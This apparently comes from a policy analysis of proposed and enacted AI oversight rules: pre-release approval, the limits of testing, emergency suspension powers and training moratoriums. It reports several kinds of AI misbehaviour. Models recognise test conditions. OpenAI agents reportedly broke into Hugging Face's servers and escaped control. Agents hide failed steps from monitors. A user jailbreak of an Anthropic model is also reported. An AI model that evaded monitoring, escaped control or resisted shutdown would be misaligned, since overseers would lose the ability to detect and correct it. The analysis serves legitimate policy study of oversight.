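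More teams would shorten the queue, but the government needs people who understand frontier models and hold security clearances, and developers pay such people very well. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the clearances. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the technical work would need.

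Drug regulation offers a possible way to fund AI reviews and keep them prompt. Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and the agency has accepted targets for how quickly it decides. A similar fee for AI developers would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But it would make the reviewer partly dependent on the companies it reviews, so Congress would have to set the fee and require payment whatever the review's outcome.

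### Approving training or approving release

Salvador's scheme has two approval points because each catches problems that the other misses. Before training, there is no model to test, but the authority can examine the developer's plan, security, record, tests on its previous model, and forecasts from smaller training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used models trained with far less computation to forecast accurately how well the finished model would predict text. It also acknowledges that some abilities remained hard to predict. An official could therefore have a fair idea of how well a planned model would predict text but very little idea of whether it could break into a bank's computer systems.

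That makes a training permit a poor way to decide whether a model is dangerous, but a better way to set conditions. The authority can require strong protection for the weights before they exist, and tests at agreed points during the run. It can also intervene before the developer has spent billions of dollars on the finished model, when stopping costs less and officials face less pressure to approve it.

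Approval for release can draw on tests of the actual model, but it comes late. In the example, the developer's staff have the model for nearly three months before the public does, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could happen in that time. None of the three American designs would let an official forbid internal use. S. 2938 comes closest, since its definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". The Energy Department could therefore demand information about a model that its developer never meant to release, and a developer that refused would face the daily fine. But the department could not order the developer to stop using the model.

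A developer waiting for permission to release a model can still use it internally to speed up its own research, so during a 30-day review it loses some sales but perhaps not much of its lead. This weakens the competitive objection to reviewing releases, but it equally weakens the idea that such a review slows the development of more dangerous models. To slow that development, a rule would have to apply before internal use, where a delay would reduce a developer's lead more if its rivals did not face it too.

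OpenAI's review before internal use and Anthropic's 14-day wait show that a checkpoint at this stage is possible. A law could require every developer to have one. Developers produce new versions all through training, so it would not be sensible to make them send every internal version to the government. A more practical rule would require them to report a model when it passes a stated level of ability, and the government would review only those models.

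### What tests can show

A test can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, for example if the model breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since a better prompt, more time or an extra tool might have led to success. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques for improving models after training and found that most of them improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A reviewer who tests a model before release may therefore underestimate what users will later be able to do with it.

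Showing that a model behaves well is harder still. If testers run it on n separate tasks and it never does anything dangerous, they can be 95 percent confident, by a statistical rule of thumb, that the true rate of failure is below about 3 / n. After 30,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. If customers then gave the model 10 million tasks a day, it might misbehave 1,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need 3 million clean runs, or 100,000 a day throughout a 30-day review. They could perhaps manage that for short questions, but not for jobs that take an agent many hours.

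The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Those models are old now, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Recognising a test does not prove that a model will behave differently in it, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

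Reviewers have some ways round a model's ability to recognise tests. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Officials could repeat such an experiment only with deep access to the model, which is a good reason to give reviewers the weights or let them work on the developer's computers. Even that may not be enough as models improve. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it was becoming harder to understand why models do what they do.

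The limits of testing are most serious for a rule that requires proof of safety. No developer can prove today that a model is safe, so officials would have to block every model or accept weaker evidence as proof. A rule that lets officials block a model when tests reveal a specific danger requires only what testers can deliver. Some dangerous models will still pass, which is a reason to keep monitoring models after release.

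### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

Supporters of approval often point out that companies already need permission to sell a drug, fly a new type of airliner or run a nuclear plant. Salvador cites the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as successful examples. The comparison supports one important claim, that an approval rule produces evidence. Drug makers run large trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. If AI developers had to convince an official, they would probably spend more on the science of testing.

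But a drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and the FDA can compare patients who took it with patients who did not. A frontier model has no single use, and its developer may alter it a month after review. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while an AI-assisted attack may harm people who have never used the model. Attackers will also search for the failures that testing missed.

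The FAA's method for approving aircraft cannot yet be applied to neural networks, although aircraft look like a closer match because they are complicated machines that can kill hundreds of people. FAA guidance for airliners aims to keep any failure that would cause a catastrophe below about one in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a prototype for that long, so engineers work out how often each part fails and add backups, so that several parts would have to fail together. Researchers cannot yet divide a neural network into parts with known jobs and failure rates, so they cannot make the same calculation.

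Aviation also shows the risk of a regulator depending on a company for expertise. The FAA delegated much of its certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Investigators later found that the agency had not fully understood a new flight control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. Approval of an AI system can likewise give false comfort if the authority mostly reads what the developer sends it.

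Salvador's two approvals resemble American nuclear regulation, under which a power company traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service, largely because local authorities refused to take part in evacuation plans. A developer that trained a model and then failed to get permission to release it would face a similar loss, although it could still use the model internally or repair it and apply again. Models are harder to contain than reactors, because a thief can copy a model and run it in another country, while a reactor stays where inspectors can visit it.

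These precedents make a good case for independent scrutiny, reporting and the power to refuse approval, but they do not show that officials could certify a frontier model as safe the way they certify an airliner.

### Repeated updates

According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would require a new review before a developer deployed a model with "substantial modifications". The Commerce Department would have to define that term in its rules, which could take years. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the government still has not settled on a definition of a reportable "critical" incident under a 2022 law on cyberattacks.

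The definition of a new model matters because developers now release models so often. If each of Google's four Gemini 4 models this autumn had counted as new, a single team that needed a month per review would have finished the last review roughly four months after the first model arrived. If they had counted as versions of one model, three of them might have had no review, even if one of those was much better at hacking than the model that was reviewed.

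Whether an updated model needs a full review should probably depend on test results rather than on how much the developer has changed it. A long retraining run may only improve the model's French, while connecting the same model to a company's computer systems may make it far more dangerous without changing any parameters. The developer could repeat a short set of tests after each update, with officials checking a sample. A full review would be required only if the results had risen past an agreed level.

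Since 2022, Congress has let medical device manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes if they describe the changes and how they will check them. An AI developer could similarly get clearance for routine updates and return for review only when it wanted to make a change outside the plan. Neither the advance clearance nor the later review would cover changes that other people make to an open-weight model after downloading it, so the model's first review would have to consider the changes users are likely to make.

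### New York's release ban

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill did not appoint anyone to review models before release. As under California's SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk itself and faced a lawsuit if it broke the rule.

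The ban does not appear to have survived the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on before signing the act in December 2025. Those amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53, which has no such ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of federal and state proposals, lists safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports as features of the New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. On this reading, New York will be able to punish a developer for hiding or misreporting its safety practices, but the act will not prohibit the release of a model for being too dangerous.

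The change removed a rule that would have been difficult to apply, because "unreasonable risk" has no agreed measure for AI models. A developer would have learned what the term meant only when a court ruled on it. But the original rule had an advantage over a review with a deadline, because a developer could not have avoided it by waiting for the deadline to pass.

### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment is the most serious constitutional obstacle to an approval rule. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. If a model's weights are speech, a developer that wants to publish them can argue that an approval rule is a prior restraint.

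The encryption disputes of the 1990s give this argument some support. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges ruled again. A year later, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

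Supporters of review can reply that people don't read a model's trillion parameters to learn each other's ideas, as programmers do with source code. They can also cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. A law with that kind of aim must serve a substantial public interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A review limited to hacking and weapons would have a reasonable chance of meeting that standard, but one that examined the political content of a model's answers would probably fail.

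Whether a model's output is speech is a separate question, which the Supreme Court has not settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. That decision does not bind other courts.

The details of a review would affect its chances in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship schemes to provide a quick decision and prompt review by a court, and to put the burden of proof on the censor. If judges applied the same standard to AI, the 60-day limit in the American AI Security Act would help the act survive, while an approval rule with no deadline would probably fail. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court also objected to licensing laws that leave too much to an official's discretion. A classified threshold does little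 harm in a voluntary scheme, but in a compulsory one, a developer could hardly challenge a decision without knowing the standard. A judge would at least need to see the threshold in private.

Developers could also object to handing over their secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it promised to keep confidential. But the Court let the government demand safety data as a condition of selling pesticides, which is close to what S. 2938 would do with AI. Demands for records also raise a Fourth Amendment issue. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said that a business must usually have a chance to contest such a demand before a neutral decision-maker, with an exception for a few closely regulated industries.

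These objections affect how Congress should design a review more than whether it may create one. A president acting alone has less power to do so. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Trump's order avoids this problem by disclaiming any power to require a licence. A compulsory review would therefore need a new statute, unless an existing one, such as the export control laws, already gave the government enough authority.

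## Emergency orders to suspend a model

A compulsory review takes time from every developer, including those whose models turn out to be harmless. An emergency power places little burden on a developer until an official uses it, and it can deal with dangers that nobody found in testing. But the official has to notice the danger in time and judge it serious enough to justify an order, and legislators disagree about how serious a danger must be.

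The most detailed American proposal is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

### What the Secretary of Commerce has to find

Under the text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The Secretary must find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", where imminent means "present or impending". The definition of catastrophic risk covers three things:

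- Size: one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count.
- Cause: the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; or it commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a person, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.
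- Likelihood: the risk is "foreseeable and material".

The bill sets no minimum probability for the disaster. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster is an expected loss of $100 million. One official might call that risk material, while another might dismiss it because the disaster will almost certainly not happen. The trigger may therefore be easier to meet than the figures of 50 people and $1 billion suggest, since the Secretary has to show only that a large disaster could happen soon. The injury threshold is also much lower than the damage threshold, because one bad train crash can seriously injure 51 people.

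An order can apply only to particular customers, purposes or means of access, or allow the model to run only with stated safeguards. For example, Commerce could let a developer keep testing a model's hacking ability, but only on computers with no internet access. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models that the developer trains largely on the suspended model's outputs. This stops a developer from slightly retraining a suspended model and continuing to run it under a new name. However, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not affect a stranger who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

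### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the danger exists. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent to wait, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing and offer the same chance promptly afterwards. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

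Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on 1 March:

1. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
2. Commerce must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer asks on the last day, the decision is due by 10 April.
3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it.
4. For a final order, the Secretary must make the full finding and set out the facts and reasons in writing. An order issued on 15 April lapses on 14 July, after 90 days.
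5. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but must make a new finding each time.

A developer can shorten the first stage by asking for a hearing early, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer asks on 2 March, the order ends by 8 April. If Commerce misses its deadline, the delay helps the developer, because the 45 days keep running and Commerce cannot issue a final order until it has decided.

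At the hearing, Commerce must share all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is well short of proof. The Secretary also chooses who runs the hearing. The hearing may correct an honest mistake, but it offers weak protection against a Secretary who has already decided the result.

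The developer can also apply at any time to have the order lifted. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, and must lift the order if the developer has met the order's conditions or the imminent danger has passed.

### Court review and the only federal route

Until a final order follows a provisional one, a developer can challenge the provisional order in court only by claiming that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. After that, it can bring an ordinary challenge in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a timetable within ten days but has no deadline for deciding. The order normally stays in force during the case. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and so may have to uphold an order despite disagreeing with it.

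If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse and never issues a final one, no court can decide whether the evidence supported it. Commerce does not have to publish provisional orders either, although committees in Congress receive a copy within three days. A Secretary could therefore hold up a company's launch for 45 days without justifying the decision to a judge. The Secretary could not do it again on the same facts, but one well-timed delay might be enough to punish a company. The lack of review also makes section 8 vulnerable to the argument from *Freedman v. Maryland* that a government that stops speech must let a court decide promptly. Letting developers sue, for example, ten days after a provisional order would largely solve both problems.

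Section 8 also limits the government's other powers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the section as the only way any federal actor, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order based substantially on that ground, and the order would be unenforceable.

The clause responds to a real problem. In June, Commerce used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. Lieu, the sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, called this improvising with "a blunt trade instrument". But an official could avoid the clause by giving another reason, such as espionage, or by calling the danger serious but not imminent. Oddly, the clause would leave the government freer to use other laws against moderate dangers than against the worst ones.

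These details come from the July text. The outline that Trahan released on 19 November would change which state laws the bill displaces, and the new version may also change section 8. Another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wants to add language on containing AI systems in response to the Hugging Face intrusion (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

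Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary has to determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
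- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Its developer or operator loses control of it, meaning that it pursues a goal they did not intend.

The government's response must be proportionate to the incident. According to Anadolu Agency, it might begin by restricting access, reducing the system's computing power or disabling one ability before ordering a shutdown. Homeland Security would have no way to shut down a model directly, so the company would have to carry out the order. Companies would need to build the necessary controls in advance, and Homeland Security could require them to be able to move customers to a backup or an older model. Without that preparation, an official may hesitate to suspend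 a model that hospitals or power companies rely on, because they would have nothing to replace it with.

The bill gives the developer weaker safeguards than section 8 does. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but neither step suspends the order. The order has no expiry date, and the Secretary has no express duty to lift it once the danger has passed.

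The trigger is also too high in one respect, because officials have no power to act until an incident has occurred, even if they learn that a model is likely to cause a disaster next week. But three of the four kinds of incident require no damage, which makes the trigger too low for minor events. An AI agent that hid a failed step from the software monitoring it would arguably qualify, and agents do such things fairly often. The duty of proportionality should prevent a shutdown over something so small, but the courts would enforce that duty only after the order had taken effect.

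### Anthropic's draft, the Senate talks and the SAFE AI outline

In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. It sets the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but covers fewer causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. No other federal agency could suspend one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill in November as an early, private draft.

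Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the model is already suspended when the developer gets to court, and the developer has to show that the order was unlawful. Anthropic's draft lets the model keep running until the government has persuaded a judge.

Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the Senate talks in September on blocking unsafe models. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that developers could challenge a block in federal court, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. They also discussed a duty of care, under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test their products. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants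 to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that nobody had yet explained what would count as reasonable, and that President Trump considered existing powers adequate. According to Stan, no text had appeared by 14 September.

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a House bill called the SAFE AI Act, the same name as Senator Warner's proposal. Jacobs said the bill would include "targeted emergency authority to stop" models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors also promised due process, and were still asking experts to comment on the legislative text.

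### The European Commission's power

The European Commission's power over general-purpose models comes from Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer:

- comply with its duties under the act
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

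A systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of serious, large-scale harm across the EU from the most capable models. The act calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine under Article 101. The condition of serious concern applies only to requests to reduce a risk, so Article 93 sets no separate condition for a recall. But EU law generally requires official measures to be proportionate, so the Commission could hardly recall a model over a missing document.

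The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and can make any commitments the developer offers binding. A restriction has no fixed time limit. The developer can challenge it in the EU's General Court, but it stays in force unless the court suspends it. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model since then, although a dialogue could easily take place in private.

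| Proposal or law | Trigger | Who decides | Measures | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Hearing at Commerce; district court after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Proportionate steps, up to shutdown | No limit | Reconsideration; appeals court |
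| AEGIS draft | Same figures as FRONTIER, fewer causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Suspend release or use | Not reported | The judge decides before any suspension |
| Senate draft | Model judged unsafe | Federal government, details unsettled | Block release | Not reported | Federal court |
| SAFE AI outline | Serious and immediate danger | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Stop a dangerous model | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Due process promised |
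| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall | No limit | EU General Court |

### Applied to the Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July fits the causes in section 8 well. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control, and section 8 covers internal tests like the one they were in. But the harm was nowhere near $1 billion, so to issue an order, the Secretary would have had to argue that the same agents could soon have attacked something more important, such as a hospital network or a bank. That argument is plausible, since hundreds of agents had joined the attack and OpenAI had missed several warnings. OpenAI could have replied that it had already contained the agents, so no danger was impending. A provisional order that kept the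 models off the internet might have survived a hearing, but a full suspension would have been much harder to defend.

The Kill Switch Act exempts testing by requiring that a covered incident occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would not appear to trigger the new authority. The sponsors did not write the exemption with this break-in in mind, since the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

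Homeland Security could still argue that the exemption didn't apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the environment was no longer controlled once agents had reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI would answer that its evaluation was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't require to be in a controlled environment. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument.

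It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. A company qualifies if it earns at least $500 million from a system it makes available to others, but an incident can involve any AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The bill could be read broadly, so that OpenAI qualifies because of its products and its unreleased models are then covered too, or narrowly, so that only the systems OpenAI sells are covered.

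Exempting tests makes sense because red-teamers try to provoke bad behaviour, and companies would have a reason to test less if every success could lead to a government order. But the exemption should end when a test affects somebody else's computers, a change the sponsors could make in one sentence.

The other designs would have done little. Anthropic's draft uses the same harm figures as section 8, and it would have required the government to convince a judge first. The Senate draft applies to release, and OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. The Commission's power to restrict or recall applies to models on the market, and it took effect three weeks after the break-in.

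An emergency order could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI traced it to its agents only a week after it ended. To act in time, officials would have needed the earlier warnings, which stayed inside the company. The FRONTIER Act would require a private verifier assessing one of the largest developers to tell Commerce within 72 hours of determining that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the verifier would first have to reach that conclusion, and OpenAI's own staff had misjudged the warnings.

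### Applied to the Fable 5 jailbreak

The government's action against Anthropic in June concerned a jailbreak, a way for users to get around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Anthropic described the flaws as minor and common to other models, according to Just Security. The government did not publish its order, reasons or legal basis, so it is hard to say how strong the evidence was.

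Section 8 could apply if the jailbreak let users obtain help with a cyber weapon that was "not publicly available". Anthropic could say that the same help was publicly available from other companies' models. The bill partly addresses this defence by excluding information available in a similar form elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so a competitor's equally unsafe chatbot would not count. Anthropic would still have an argument, because the exclusion covers information while the main definition covers assistance. The Secretary would also have to show that an attack doing over $1 billion in damage was impending, which would be very difficult if the flaws were as minor as Anthropic said.

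Even if the Secretary succeeded, section 8 would have changed how the government acted. Anthropic would normally have had a chance to fix the flaw before any order. Commerce could have restricted only hacking requests, and it would have had to publish its reasons, with redactions, after a final order.

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the jailbreak, because the incidents in the bill mostly involve a system acting against its developer or operator, and a jailbreak is done by a user. Homeland Security would have had to wait until someone used the jailbreak to do $100 million in damage or kill ten people, and even then it would have had to classify the result as unintended conduct by the system. Lieu cites both the June controls and the Hugging Face intrusion as reasons to pass his bill, but as written it might well not have covered either.

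Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could have relied on the risk of a cyberattack, but it would have had to show a judge evidence of how large and imminent the danger was. Article 93 might suit a similar case better. If an evaluation raised serious concern, the Commission could request a fix and restrict the model only if the fix failed. However, the evaluation and dialogue could take longer than an attacker would need.

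### Too late or too easily

A high trigger means officials may have to wait until it is too late to prevent a disaster, while a low one gives them an excuse to stop models for political reasons. Critics of the AEGIS draft mostly worry that its trigger is too high. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or about AI-powered fraud. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so most of this criticism applies to it too.

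Whether the figures are too high depends on what the order does. Suppose a developer sells $40 billion of access to a model each year. Suspending it completely for 45 days costs:

$40 billion × 45 / 365 = $4.9 billion

On these figures, a complete suspension isn't worth it to prevent $1 billion in damage, even if the damage is certain. It is worth it to prevent a $100 billion disaster if the chance of one is above about 5 percent. If the order only switches off help with hacking, which accounts for 2 percent of sales, it costs about $0.1 billion. That is worth it if there is more than a 10 percent chance of $1 billion in damage, or more than a 50 percent chance of $200 million. But neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AEGIS draft would allow even this narrow order to prevent $200 million in damage, unless more than 50 people might also die or be seriously injured.

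Lost sales are only a rough measure of the cost, because some customers can switch to another model while others may have no good substitute. These estimates also assume that the order works. But they suggest that a threshold of $1 billion is too high for a narrow restriction and too low for a complete suspension of a leading model. A better law would let officials impose narrow restrictions on weaker grounds and require stronger grounds for a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act does this loosely by requiring proportionality. Section 8 requires the same size of danger for every order, and the Secretary needs a stronger case only to make an order last longer.

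Experience with other industries suggests that officials are more likely to act too late than too often. Since 1962, US drug law has allowed the health secretary to suspend approval of a drug at once if it is an "imminent hazard" to public health. The government appears to have used this power only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. But companies often withdraw a dangerous drug when the FDA asks, and the threat of suspension may help persuade them.

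The Boeing 737 MAX is a more worrying example. After the first crash in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft but let them fly while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded them the following March, three days after the second crash. A lower legal threshold would have made no difference, because officials already had enough evidence to ground the aircraft and misjudged how long they could wait.

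The power to suspend an AI model is more likely to be misused than similar powers over drugs and aircraft, because the government has strong political and military interests in what the leading models do and who can use them. It seldom has such interests in a diabetes drug, for example. Officials may therefore be slow to suspend a dangerous model, or may rush to suspend one because they dislike the company that made it.

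### Whether a judge should decide first

Anthropic proposes to guard against misuse by requiring a judge's approval. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's AEGIS draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic responded to the coverage by calling its proposals "sensible policies" and saying the draft would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Anthropic has an obvious interest in the design, since it is one of the companies whose models the government has restricted without a judge's approval.

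Before the draft became public, the advocacy group Encode AI and other groups signed a letter to Senate leaders calling for mandatory standards set by government rather than by AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, dated 16 September. An emergency power alone would not meet that demand, whoever decides when to use it, because officials would act only against extreme dangers and developers would otherwise keep setting their own rules.

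Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the danger is urgent enough. Evidence is a greater difficulty than speed. A judge with no technical staff would have to assess a claim about what a model might soon do, perhaps from classified tests, and might reasonably refuse to shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users on such evidence. Requiring a judge's approval could therefore prevent orders when officials are least certain, including orders based on early warnings, which are usually uncertain.

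American surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order but must apply to a judge within seven days. Congress could similarly let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model at once and require a judge's approval within a week. That would be fast enough for most emergencies, and a Secretary acting for political reasons could suspend a model for only a few days, compared with 45 under section 8.

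### When only one developer has to stop

An emergency order usually applies to one developer while its rivals keep working. That is fair if only one model is dangerous, but it makes the order a heavier penalty than its length suggests. Under section 8, a provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days. On Gan's illustrative figures, a developer that finishes that much later than two equal rivals has about a 26 percent chance of winning the prize, instead of 33 percent. The developer would lose much less of its lead if the order suspended sales but allowed internal use.

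Fear of falling behind competitors may also discourage developers from reporting problems. A company that tells Commerce about a dangerous ability may have to suspend its model, while a rival whose model has the same ability does not, because it looked less carefully or said nothing. Rivals would also have a reason to send Commerce evidence against each other, some of it useful, but Commerce would need to check it carefully.

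The Secretary could reduce these effects by testing comparable models whenever one developer reports a danger, and by ordering every developer whose model poses the same danger to take the same precautions. Section 8 would allow this but not require it, and the Secretary would have to make a separate finding for each model. If Anthropic was right that other companies' models had the same flaws as Fable 5, restricting Anthropic alone did little to protect the public from those flaws and gave its rivals an advantage.

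## Bans and moratoriums on training

A moratorium stops all developers at once, so it does not penalize one while its rivals carry on. It also requires no finding about any particular model, whereas Commerce would have to set out the evidence against a model to keep it suspended under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. Congress decides on a moratorium once for the whole industry, and no developer gets to argue that its own model is safe. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of lawmaking in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), which held that a general rule does not entitle each person it affects to a hearing.

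A moratorium stops harmless models along with dangerous ones, and it is harder to end than an emergency order. An emergency order can lapse once the developer has fixed the fault, but a moratorium doesn't depend on a fault in any one model, so the government has to choose some other event to end it.

### What each proposal would stop

The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", as Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quoted it in a draft of a later Sanders bill. It asked laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. It did not ask them to stop AI work in general.

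Nobody could have verified such a pause, because "more powerful than GPT-4" had no agreed measure. OpenAI had declined to publish how much computing GPT-4 took, so a rival could not have known whether its next model was covered. Google kept training Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his AI company, xAI, less than four months later. He said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

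In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The proposed ban had no time limit and did not cover existing products, so people who were happy with those products could sign too.

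The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than either appeal. Senator Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Casar introduced his version, H.R. 10538, a day later. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced work. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not already available. Based on the earlier figures for Nvidia's H100, 20,000 of these chips would reach that threshold in about two weeks.

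Companies could keep selling their existing chatbots. But if the ban on modification also covers those chatbots, a developer that discovered a new jailbreak could not retrain its model to resist it. Congress could easily add an exception for repairs.

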